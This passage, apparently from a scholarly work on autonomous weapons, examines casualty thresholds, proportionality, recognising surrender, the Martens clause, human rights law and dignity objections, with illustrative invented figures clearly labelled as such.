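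American capacity to check estimates of civilian harm has recently shrunk. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that work to protect civilians was largely "inactive". The department's centre for preventing civilian casualties had gone from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

### One building by day and by night

Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies a warehouse across the street from an apartment block. The block has three floors, each 100 by 40 feet, for a total of 12,000 square feet. Half of this lies in the outer part of the bomb's hazard area. The population table has 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 10 by night. (These densities are invented, since the public version of the table is blank.) The estimates are:

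- by day: 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties
- by night: 6 × 10 × 0.25 = 15 casualties

The method counts the dead and the injured together. If one casualty in three died, another invented figure, the expected deaths would be two by day and five by night.

Suppose the threshold is 10 casualties. The commander in the field may then approve the attack by day, and her staff will mark the target "day attack only". To attack at night, she would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. This restriction protects residents who are at home at night, but it may put more pedestrians at risk, because the street between the buildings is probably busiest by day and the method leaves out most of the people on it.

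The estimate can also change abruptly. If planners moved the aim point slightly closer to the block, so that one corner fell in the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0. Even with the same floor area affected, the estimates would be 24 by day and 60 by night, both well above the threshold.

### What a threshold tracks

Now suppose the enemy commander moves out overnight with his staff, leaving a clerk and a spare radio in the warehouse. The apartment block and its residents are the same, so the estimates of civilian harm don't change. The table compares the threshold with a rough judgement of proportionality.

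| Attack | Estimated casualties | Threshold of 10 | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters directing an offensive, by day | 6 | Field commander may approve | Probably proportionate |
| The same headquarters, by night | 15 | Higher approval needed | Possibly proportionate |
| A clerk and a spare radio, by day | 6 | Field commander may approve | Almost certainly excessive |
| A clerk and a spare radio, by night | 15 | Higher approval needed | Excessive |

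Let H be the expected civilian harm from an attack and A the anticipated military advantage. The attack is proportionate only if H ≤ f(A), where f(A) is the most harm a reasonable commander would accept for that advantage. It is within the threshold if H ≤ N. Nobody can write out f exactly, and reasonable commanders would disagree about it, but it must fall as the advantage falls and reach zero when there is no advantage left. N stays the same whatever the advantage. A weapon that obeys only the threshold therefore responds to changes in expected harm but not to changes in the advantage, although the law requires harm to be judged in relation to advantage.

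People who defend the use of thresholds make the same point. In response to press criticism of the thresholds Israel used in Gaza, JINSA, an American security think tank, argued that such figures indicate nothing about whether a particular attack is proportionate. An attack within the threshold may still be disproportionate, and one above it may be lawful. When people apply the threshold, it mainly determines who makes the judgement. A field commander who receives an estimate of six casualties still has to judge whether that would be excessive, but a weapon that has the threshold as its firing rule fires without that judgement being made.

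People can skip this weighing too. The Joint Chiefs' fifth question has two parts: whether the harm would be excessive, and then whether a higher commander needs to decide. Their chapter on casualty estimates repeats only the second part. The chapter does restate the law, but a tired officer may find it easier to compare two numbers than to weigh a headquarters against a block of flats.

The Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Joint Chiefs' chairman, defended such cutoffs because they force commanders to discuss civilian casualties before a campaign. This is a good reason to set a threshold for people, but not for a weapon, which doesn't hold such discussions.

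### Many strikes below the threshold

A casualty threshold for each strike also does not limit the total. If a weapon on a long patrol makes 40 attacks with an estimate of 6 casualties each, it will cause about 240 casualties without exceeding its limit of 10 per strike. A commander who approved the attacks one at a time might begin to object after the fifth or tenth, particularly if the most valuable targets had been hit first, but the weapon would apply the same limit to the fortieth attack as to the first.

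The estimates omit some harm. A "low" result at the first four levels produces no casualty figure, although a small risk remains outside the hazard area. If one person stood just outside that area in each of 100 strikes, with a 5 percent chance of a serious wound, about five people would be seriously wounded and the estimates would include none of them.

Programmers could also limit the total casualties the weapon may cause. The limit would eventually stop the weapon, but like the threshold, it would ignore military advantage, and the weapon might use up its allowance on lorries before a missile launcher appeared. The law does not clearly settle how to add up strikes. If a state treats a whole patrol as one attack so that it can count the combined advantage, it must also count the combined harm to be consistent. Someone then has to judge before launch whether the patrol's military advantage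 is likely to justify the civilian harm.

### Deciding before launch

There are good reasons to make that judgement early, when trained analysts at headquarters can study recent images, consult lawyers and compare several weapons. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) outlines a 40-hour course in the method, including four hours on casualty estimates. When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground may make a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that carries more risk.

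Planners can also choose conditions in which proportionality is easy to judge. They can weigh the largest number of civilians the weapon could harm in its area against the least valuable target on its list. If an attack would be proportionate even in that case, it would be proportionate in any other case within those limits. A patrol over empty sea could pass this test, but one over a road with buses probably could not. Devitt's advance control directives rely on similar limits, since they govern a machine for a specified period in which people cannot intervene.

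Outside such conditions, an early assessment can go wrong because people move. In March 2016 Dutch aircraft bombed a university building in Mosul that American intelligence had identified as housing for Islamic State members. According to Just Security, the intelligence and the estimate of civilian harm were seven weeks old. The fighters seem to have left by then, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. Seven civilians died. Ten years later the Dutch defence minister apologised and acknowledged that the building had not been a legitimate military objective, according to Dutch News' *Dutch apologise to victims of Mosul bombing in 2016* (2026).

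Dutch investigators found that seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, which is still classified. The American manual calls estimates "perishable", but it requires analysts to warn the commander about the age of images only when they are at least 90 days old.

Much shorter delays can matter too. A declassified US assessment published by Airwars (2022) describes a strike on one man. After the aircraft had released the weapon, three other men changed direction and walked towards him into the hazard area. People watching the target understood the problem, and the crew or their controllers tried to abort. It was too late to stop the weapon, and all four men apparently died.

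A target's value can also fall between launch and attack, and this is often harder to see from the air than a crowd is. A missile launcher is worth less once it has fired its only missile, and the warehouse in the example looks the same after the headquarters has moved out.

### Letting machines update the estimate

One answer is to divide the judgement between people and the machine. Before launch, people assess the military advantage of attacking each kind of target and set a ceiling on the civilian harm they would accept for it. During the flight, the machine counts the people nearby and holds fire if the expected harm is above the ceiling. In the warehouse example, the commander might allow 20 civilian casualties while the headquarters is directing the offensive and none once it has left. This is better than a single threshold for all targets because the ceiling reflects the advantage,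 at least as it was when she set it.

Not all recent proposals leave the judgment of military advantage to people. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a 2025 paper on testing autonomous systems in simulations, considers a weapon that scores both proportionality and "force protection", which it uses as an approximation of military advantage. The weapon could run many scenarios, calculate how much weight to give each score, and then decide whether to fire. Methods that derive weights from data usually give more weight to whatever varies most among the options. They would therefore tend to give civilian deaths little weight when every option would kill about the same number of civilians, even though those deaths are no less important.

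The example in that paper assumes that the weapon detects 92 percent of non-combatants. If ten civilians were near a target and each detection were independent, the weapon would detect all ten only 43 percent of the time (0.92¹⁰). But detection errors often occur together. A camera that can't see into a cellar misses everyone in it, and the attackers in Mosul in 2017 likewise failed to detect the people in a cellar.

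*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human planner and an AI agent assessing proportionality together. They spend an hour considering how to disable an enemy air-defence network without firing on it, and weigh the military advantage against the loss of civilian fibre-optic connections. The calculated advantage falls below zero during the hour, partly because the model ties it to how much authority the team has. But disabling the network would hurt the enemy just as much whoever had the authority to decide, so the formula is partly measuring something other than military advantage.

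Other sources would use machines mainly to inform people. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) calls for detailed digital pictures of the civilian surroundings, updated in real time for human decision-makers. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for weighing AI results against the current situation, usually with some form of human control. Both approaches need a communications link if the weapon is already in flight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) describes autonomous systems that may have no link and act faster than a commander can intervene. Its executable clauses could set a ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target, but the machine would have to apply it alone.

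In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) objects to the growing reliance on numbers. Dorsey accepts that AI can help protect civilians, but warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and weaken commanders' judgement. Dorsey argues that casualty cutoffs had already begun this change and that AI speeds it up. The objection is weaker against machines that only count people than against those that score military advantage, because a commander who learns that a bus has stopped beside the target has more to base her judgement on.

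A machine that only counts civilians should be able to stop an attack, like the blocking part of Arkin's ethical governor, but not to permit one that the planners' estimate had ruled out, because failing to see civilians is poor evidence that there are none. The casualty ceiling is loaded before launch, so it can also go out of date. If the enemy staff leaves the warehouse and only a spare radio remains, a weapon the commander cannot reach will still apply the old limit of 20 casualties.

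## Surrender and fighters out of action

A target can lose its value after a weapon is launched, and a soldier can also surrender in that time. By dropping his rifle and raising his hands, he cancels the reason for attacking him.

This makes surrender the hardest test of tracking. A ceasefire or a new rule of engagement comes from the weapon's own side, which can pass it on if the link works. But an enemy soldier often surrenders where headquarters can't see him, and the link can't convey the surrender unless a person or machine nearby detects it. Planners can't enter it before launch either, because the soldier is still fighting at that point.

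### What Article 41 requires

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Any one of three grounds is enough:

- The person is in the power of the opposing side.
- The person clearly expresses an intention to surrender.
- The person is unconscious, or otherwise so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself.

In all three cases, the protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. According to a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, an online resource on international criminal law, the rule covers the time between when a soldier leaves the fight and when he has the more secure status of a prisoner of war.

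Article 41 also covers someone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight in the circumstances, so an attacker who fails to look can still breach it. But Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that such an attack is a war crime under the Protocol only if the attacker knows the person's status. A force whose weapons cannot detect surrender might therefore breach Article 41 repeatedly without anyone committing that crime.

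*The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) proposes a three-part test for surrender in land warfare. The soldier must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, a reasonable opponent must be able to notice it in the circumstances, and he must submit unconditionally to his captors, for example by lying down when they tell him to. Retreating does not count as surrender. Attackers generally have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, even if the enemy is badly outgunned.

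Most military manuals that describe a signal accept laying down weapons and raising hands as signs of surrender, but they differ on the white flag. French and Belgian manuals treat it as surrender, American ones treat it as a request to negotiate, and the British manual allows for both. The law gives no comprehensive guidance on signals, according to DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, so a programmer has no official list to work from.

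An incident from the Iraq war bears on whether people can surrender to a machine. The crew of a US Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents wanted to surrender. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer advised that they "cannot surrender to aircraft", and the crew killed them. Buchan agrees with a critic who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong", because people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if their signal is clear. If so, Article 41 still binds a drone's users even though the drone cannot take prisoners.

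### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) assumes that some autonomous weapons can reliably tell military targets from civilian ones, and asks whether using them would be ethical if they could not recognise surrender.

Part of the difficulty is perception. Finding a soldier in an image is easier than seeing that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up, especially through smoke or in bad light. In 2015 Sparrow expected recognizing surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Vision software has improved since then, which weakens this part of his argument, but the rest depends less on perception.

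Signals of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Sparrow argues that because the signals vary, recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intend the enemy to see this, and intend to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third is necessary because surrender resembles a promise, in that giving the signal sincerely itself changes the soldier's status. A man who raises his arms to pull himself out of a trench may look much the same for a second, but he has none of these intentions.

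Soldiers can also fake surrender, which is a form of perfidy. A weapon that accepted every sign of surrender would be easy to fool, since troops could raise their hands when it arrived and start fighting again when it left. If they surrendered again, the weapon would have to judge whether the first surrender had been false and whether the second was too. People on the spot can misjudge a surrender. At Goose Green in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. One group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, unaware of the flag, was still fighting.

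A weapon could be required to recognize surrender as reliably as soldiers actually do, as reliably as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Sparrow does not choose between these standards. He thinks that people who justify the rules of war by their consequences should accept the first, because a machine that met it would make war no worse. People who think that each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should demand at least the second. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 also seem closest to the second standard.

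Sparrow considers four ways round the problem and finds each of them incomplete.

| Proposal | Sparrow's main objections |
|---|---|
| The weapon asks a person for permission | It must ask before every attack, or it will miss the surrenders it fails to notice. It also needs a link and enough time |
| It attacks only uncrewed systems, troops who are firing, or equipment instead of people | It loses much of its military value, and a shot at a gun can still kill the crew |
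| Soldiers carry electronic surrender beacons | Militias are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender to the weapon |
| Forces use it only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, as with submerged submarines | It can do far fewer jobs |

He considers the last the most promising. It also fits the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, since the signals are hardest to interpret when they come from infantry.

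### Minutes or months

Sparrow thinks a weapon's failure to recognise surrender matters much less when little time passes between launch and impact. He says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it chooses among a few targets that its user is already watching and reaches them quickly, so the user can check for surrender before launching it. A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrendered during that time, Sparrow would call its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, and would not fault the torpedo for being unable to detect the surrender.

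A weapon on a "long leash" might be an undersea vehicle that hunts all military shipping in a wide area. Nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered, and the vehicle can't check either.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that artillery shells and missiles cannot recognise or accept surrender, yet armies use them lawfully. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a version of this argument. Gunners who shell an enemy trench do not have to make a new judgement while they fire, so arguably a force that sends autonomous drones to clear the trench doesn't have to either, provided it confines them to the trench and to a short period.

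The comparison works best for short attacks. Suppose one soldier in 1,000 surrenders each hour. The chance that a given soldier surrenders during a shell's one-minute flight is then about 1 in 60,000. A munition that searches for a day will also come across people who surrendered earlier and are still waiting to be collected. If collection takes two hours, they make up about 1 in 500 of the soldiers it finds, and if it takes a day, about 1 in 40. The risk therefore depends both on how long the weapon flies and on how soon troops take prisoners into custody, which could take a long time on a front held mainly by machines.

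The reply also fails because a drone, unlike a shell, has a camera. A drone hunting through a trench may have a clear view of a man with his hands up, and may need that view to aim at him. Buchan suggests that a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles if they are readily available and using them would not compromise the mission. By the same reasoning, an attacker whose sensors have recorded a surrender has a poor excuse for ignoring it. Artillery observers can also call off the next salvo when they see soldiers surrendering.

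Sparrow raises two more objections to the long leash. First, if attackers owe the duty to take precautions to each person individually, they may not satisfy it by calculating before launch that the weapon will probably kill few surrendering people. Second, a commander who knows that her weapon can't recognise surrender has done nothing to preserve people's chance to surrender, even if she doesn't want to deny it to anyone. Whether she violates the ban on ordering that there be no survivors depends on whether the ban requires her to protect that chance or only forbids her to deny it deliberately.

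The long leash also causes trouble for tracing. If launching a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, then the more people fit the target profile, the more people its user attacks, and the more likely it is that one of them has already surrendered. The user could avoid this conclusion by holding that the machine makes each attack, but then it becomes unclear who is responsible. Wood's claim that machines cannot attack anyone, which is part of Wood's defence of these weapons, rules out this reply.

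Sparrow compares long-leash weapons to mines. A 1907 treaty bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour, which is a precedent for a time limit. But tethered naval mines and anti-tank mines remain lawful even though they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow is "conflicted". He can imagine a risk low enough to accept, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike a target months later whether or not the target had surrendered.

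### Recognition software and its setting

Riotact (2023), an Australian news site, describes a vision system that can tell whether people are standing, lying down or holding up their hands as if surrendering. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) proposes software that would recognise protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people who are hors de combat. In its example, an algorithm performs the easier task of finding the red crosses on a mobile hospital's tents and trucks.

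*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training software on war videos available online, with equal amounts of day and night footage. The software would learn to recognise people who are fighting and treat everyone else as protected. This is the right default when in doubt, though it would also spare a sniper whose rifle was out of sight. An enemy might exploit it by painting its weapons. In a pilot study, Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, report that vision software can sometimes fail when weapons have unusual colours.

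No public test appears to have measured how often any system recognises a real surrender. Even a good score would not be enough to show that a system handles surrender acceptably. Suppose, for example, that a weapon has 10,000 encounters with enemy soldiers, 100 of whom are surrendering. Its classifier recognises 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 as surrendering. The weapon then attacks 5 surrendering people and wrongly spares 198 fighters. Only 95 of its 293 surrender flags, about one in three, are correct.

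The classifier is correct in 98 percent of encounters. One that never flagged anyone as surrendering would be correct in 99 percent, so a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer a weapon that missed every surrender.

Engineers can adjust how much evidence the software needs before it raises a flag. The first and last rows of this table are also invented.

| Setting | Surrendering people attacked | Fighters wrongly spared | Flags that are right |
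|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 30 | 20 | 78% |

Troops will probably push for the last setting. They will notice when the weapon mistakenly spares fighters, because some of those fighters will shoot at them later. They will also hear that two flags in three are false. It is much harder to notice when the weapon kills a man who is surrendering, since he may look like any other casualty. Feigned surrender adds to the pressure. If 1 percent of the fighters learned to raise their hands convincingly, only about one flag in four would be right at the middle setting.

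Someone with authority over the rules of engagement should therefore choose the setting and record the reasons, so that a unit can't quietly change it after a setback. When the software flags a case, the weapon could pause the attack, rather than cancel it, until a person reviews the case. That person would review 293 cases instead of 10,000, but would never see the five surrenders that the software missed. This is Sparrow's objection to asking permission only in doubtful cases.

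### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed aircraft since at least 1991, when Iraqis on a Kuwaiti island signalled to a US Navy drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone. Its crew understood him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. *Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, a German news report, describes further apparent surrenders to drones, which Ukraine uses to break Russian morale.

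The largest reported case involves ground robots. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that it captured more than 250 Russians during Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in the Donbas. A Ukrainian commander said that in one assault his forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. People controlled the robots from command centres deep in Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) also describes them as remote-controlled. A Ukrainian video shows human soldiers guarding the prisoners, some of whom describe eating bark and grass after their supplies ran out, so hunger may have contributed as much as the robots to their surrender. CNN could not verify the video or the claim, though prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the failures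 that had led to the surrenders.

These cases show that people can surrender to a machine with a human operator, but they provide no evidence that a machine can recognise surrender by itself. The Bakhmut crew had to interpret improvised gestures and then invent a way to answer them.

Such encounters are likely to become more common. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, reports 31,398 runs by Ukrainian ground robots in October 2026. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. If any Russians had surrendered to those robots, no Ukrainian soldier would have been there to take them into custody. If jamming had also cut the link, nobody could have interpreted their signals of surrender.

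### Soldiers already in a machine's power

Some soldiers may be entitled to protection before they signal surrender. Umbrello and Wood start from Article 41's first ground for protection, being in the power of the opposing side. Under the official commentary on the Protocol, a defenceless adversary is hors de combat "whether or not he has laid down arms". Umbrello and Wood conclude that soldiers who are powerless against a machine may already be in its power.

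Umbrello and Wood begin with a case about human soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Tanker*, a coalition tank brigade far from any other friendly troops meets an Iraqi platoon on foot. The Iraqis have not surrendered, but their rifles cannot hurt the tanks and they apparently have no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews may drive on, disarm the Iraqis or capture them, but may not simply kill them. The argument holds only if the crews are fairly sure that the Iraqis cannot harm them.

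*Tanker with Trooper* adds coalition foot soldiers travelling with the tanks. The Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they can kill some of the foot soldiers, so they are still in combat. Umbrello and Wood infer that a soldier is out of combat only if he is *powerless*, meaning unable to harm his enemy, and not merely defenceless. Whether he is powerless depends on what both sides can do.

Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to kill an insurgent leader. It passes over a company of armed fighters who have no effective weapon against it, so arguably it must not attack them. If the drone is instead protecting a team of Navy SEALs who will meet the same company on the ground, it may attack. Because the same fighters can be protected from attack on one mission and not on another, Umbrello and Wood reject any single programmed rule for deciding who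 is out of action, even for one type of weapon. They want commanders to be able to change a weapon's targeting rules during an operation.

The most awkward objection concerns a distant supply train carrying tanks and their crews to the front. The crews may have no defence against an air attack and cannot yet harm anyone, but the law plainly allows the attack. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer. They reply that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. They also change the example so that the train is behind a deep river and the attacker has destroyed every bridge strong enough to carry tanks. They think the attacker should then treat the crews as out of combat, because the tanks can no longer reach the fighting. That holds only while the tanks cannot cross, and an army with portable bridges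 might restore a crossing in a night.

The objection is more damaging than Umbrello and Wood allow, because the platoon in *Tanker* resembles the original train. It cannot hurt the tanks, but it could later ambush a supply convoy. According to Buchan, American manuals and the ICRC accept attacks on retreating troops for this kind of reason. Buchan also finds no duty to spare an enemy merely because he is outgunned. On Umbrello and Wood's reading, a force could attack the company in the hills with a helicopter that the company could shoot down with its rifles, but not with a drone that it couldn't. The two authors do not insist that the soldiers in *Tanker* count as hors de combat, however, and they expect reasonable disagreement.

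Their argument is stronger when capture is possible. Suppose a soldier with an empty rifle is lying in a shell hole, with an armed drone above him and enemy infantry 50 metres away. He can't fight, flee or hide, and the infantry could capture him within minutes. It is natural to describe him as in their power even if he is too frightened to raise his hands. The drone's operator could hold fire, tell him through a loudspeaker to stay still, and watch whether he obeyed. An autonomous munition that can only search and explode could do none of this, so the people who launch it would have to prevent such encounters by choosing where and when it flies.

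## Moral and legal reasons beyond humanitarian law

A weapon that complied with every rule of humanitarian law, including the one on surrender, might still fail to track some relevant reasons, because other branches of law and morality also bear on killing in war. The weapon could respond to some of these reasons during an attack. Others concern whether people should use it at all, so improving its sensors or software would not address them.

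### The case for stopping at the law

The best argument for stopping at humanitarian law is that states have agreed to it. By August 2018 the four Geneva Conventions had 196 states parties and Additional Protocol I had 174, according to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018). Governments with very different religions and politics accepted the same texts, and no moral theory has comparable support.

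The law also contains a compromise between military necessity and humanity. For example, it lets a commander cause some civilian deaths if the military advantage is important enough, but forbids her to attack the wounded even when that would help her. A weapon that applied these rules and then made a further allowance for humanity would arguably count the same consideration twice.

If a weapon followed a moral theory instead, someone would have to choose which one. One programmer might let it kill one civilian to save five, while another would never allow this. The people near the target would then depend on a supplier's moral views, which they could neither know nor challenge. Some governments, including Russia and the United States, take a similar position in diplomacy, arguing that existing laws suffice, according to the Reuters report in ThePrint.

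The main weakness of the argument is that humanitarian law can permit an attack without settling whether a commander should make it. A force may be able to lawfully kill a company of sleeping conscripts an hour before a ceasefire, and the reason to spare them has to come from outside that law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise treats ethical concerns as matters states must address in addition to the legal requirements.

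### The Martens clause

Humanitarian law itself refers to standards outside its written rules, in a provision known as the Martens clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over how much authority an occupying army should have. Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles of international law derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS contains the clause almost word for word, along with a separate call for "due regard for ethical considerations".

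Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. In the 1996 nuclear weapons case at the International Court of Justice, Britain argued that the clause cannot make a weapon illegal by itself, so a critic must also find a rule of customary law. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the clause's words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends either humanity or conscience is unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that the two standards help lawyers interpret unclear rules.

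Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons fail both standards. It says they cannot feel the compassion that leads people to treat each other humanely, and it cites opinion surveys, experts' open letters and the positions of governments as evidence that they offend the public conscience. But only 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban in July 2018. More than 100 wanted a binding instrument of some kind, though a state can want rules for a weapon without finding it abhorrent.

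In a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, Sparrow doubts that polls can reveal the public conscience. Nobody can reliably survey the whole world, answers change with the wording of the question, and most respondents know little about autonomous weapons. Experts know more but tend to come from the powerful countries that are developing the weapons. Sparrow would look instead to the conclusions of open and inclusive public debate, because people who have to persuade others must give reasons that go beyond their own interests. He does not claim that such a debate has already condemned autonomous weapons, and his proposal leaves unclear who would decide when the debate is finished.

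Other critics find "humanity" too vague to use. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, defends it by drawing on *ubuntu*, an African notion of humanity, and notes that the idea of humanity has influenced human rights, humanitarian and criminal law. A vague idea can lead to a precise rule. In the discussions before the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, experts appealed to the Martens clause, and the result was a prohibition that engineers can apply.

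The clause therefore mainly gives states a reason to consider when deciding which weapons to allow. It gives a weapon nothing to detect in individual targets, because the public conscience does not vary between them. On Cassese's reading, though, it could influence a weapon's settings. For example, where lawyers disagree about what a white flag means, designers could resolve the doubt by setting the weapon to hold fire.

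### Human rights law

Human rights law forbids the arbitrary taking of life in both war and peace. In combat, however, humanitarian law supplies the more specific rules, and a killing is generally arbitrary if it breaks them. So a weapon that complied with humanitarian law in combat would usually not violate the right to life.

The two bodies of law differ more when soldiers or police use force outside combat. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out three requirements: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate to the threat the person poses, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. In humanitarian law, proportionality instead concerns harm to bystanders.

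Suppose the brigade that held the river now occupies a town, and at night its drone detects a man climbing into a fuel depot. On a thermal camera, a saboteur would look the same as a thief. If the man is a saboteur fighting for the enemy, humanitarian law may allow the drone to attack him. If he is a thief, soldiers should challenge him and try to arrest him, and may shoot only to protect life.

A machine could respond to some of these reasons, for example by giving a warning and waiting. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could calm a standoff as a person could, and warns that a robot might mistake people's fear of it for a threat. The first claim is less convincing now that software can hold a conversation, but the second does not depend on how well the machine talks. People would also have to tell the weapon which body of law applied. A munition that can only search and explode cannot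 try lesser force first, which is a reason not to use it for policing at all.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, similarly says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons unless it has first been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

### The law on resort to war

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against other states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Humanitarian law applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so a weapon that fully complies with it could still be used in a war of aggression.

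A weapon cannot respond to this reason by examining its target, because the defender's tank and the aggressor's may be the same model. The difference lies in what the two governments did before the war. At most, a government can turn its legal position into a restriction, such as an order not to cross into a neutral country.

Critics also argue that these weapons would make wars easier to start and so weaken Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Amoroso reviews this claim alongside the objections from humanitarian law. If the claim is right, it gives states a reason to limit how many such weapons they acquire, even if every attack is lawful. But the same argument applies to any weapon that lets a government fight without risking its own people, including cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It is a reason against autonomous weapons in particular only if autonomy makes the problem noticeably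 worse.

### The soldier in the bath

Some soldiers spare enemies whom they may lawfully kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected such cases from memoirs and called the recurring figure the "naked soldier". George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Robert Graves, in the First World War, had a bathing German in his sights. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

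Walzer does not conclude that the shot would have been wrong. A bathing soldier has not surrendered, and he will put his uniform back on. But for a moment the rifleman sees him as a person like himself, and some people cannot shoot after that. Others still shoot, as Graves's sergeant did, so mercy is an unreliable protection.

A weapon's software might recognise a man who is undressed and unarmed, and a commander could order it to spare such men when they pose no immediate danger. This policy of restraint may be a good one, but it would not reproduce what happened to Orwell. He had no such order, and no list of situations that call for restraint would be complete.

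It is less clear that a weapon fails the tracking condition if it shows no mercy. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the reasons in a situation do not always favour a single best act. If a soldier may either shoot or hold fire, a machine that shoots has not failed to track the reasons. But someone still has to choose between the two, and a designer who sets the default to "attack" makes the choice Orwell made about one man for every bathing soldier the weapon encounters.

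### Dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that people killed by a machine are wronged even if the machine makes no mistakes. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, describes the weapons as a further stage in depersonalising force. Remote control already lets people be physically absent when a weapon fires. Autonomy would make them "psychologically" absent too, because nobody would decide at that moment to fire. Asaro (2012) argues that people have a duty not to let an automated process initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate.

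The argument is that respect for a person requires somebody to consider whether he in particular has to die. An autonomous weapon attacks whoever fits a description, without anyone having considered him, so on this view he dies as an object that matched a profile. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points, and it expects this problem to remain even if the machines learn to assess their targets correctly.

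The first step is the easiest to challenge. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider the men in it one by one, and Ekelhof's pilot knew almost nothing about the people in the compound. If dignity requires individual consideration, much of ordinary warfare violates it. Defenders can reply that a gunner at least decides to attack those people, in that place, at that moment. But this may be little comfort to a man under shellfire, who has no more chance to plead for his life than a man attacked by an autonomous drone.

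Sharkey (2018) reviews several critics who reject dignity as a basis for a ban and notes that the meaning of dignity is uncertain. The dignity argument also faces a problem when an autonomous weapon would kill fewer people. If it killed two bystanders in an attack where a human crew would have killed five, the three people spared would have dignity too. Anyone who still preferred the crew would have to explain to them why the manner of killing mattered more than their lives.

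The objection is strongest where Heyns applies it, to attacks on people rather than on missiles or radars. It bears on whether to use the weapon against people at all. No improvement in tracking would answer it, because it concerns how the decision is made and would remain even if every decision were correct.

### Fighters on an unjust side

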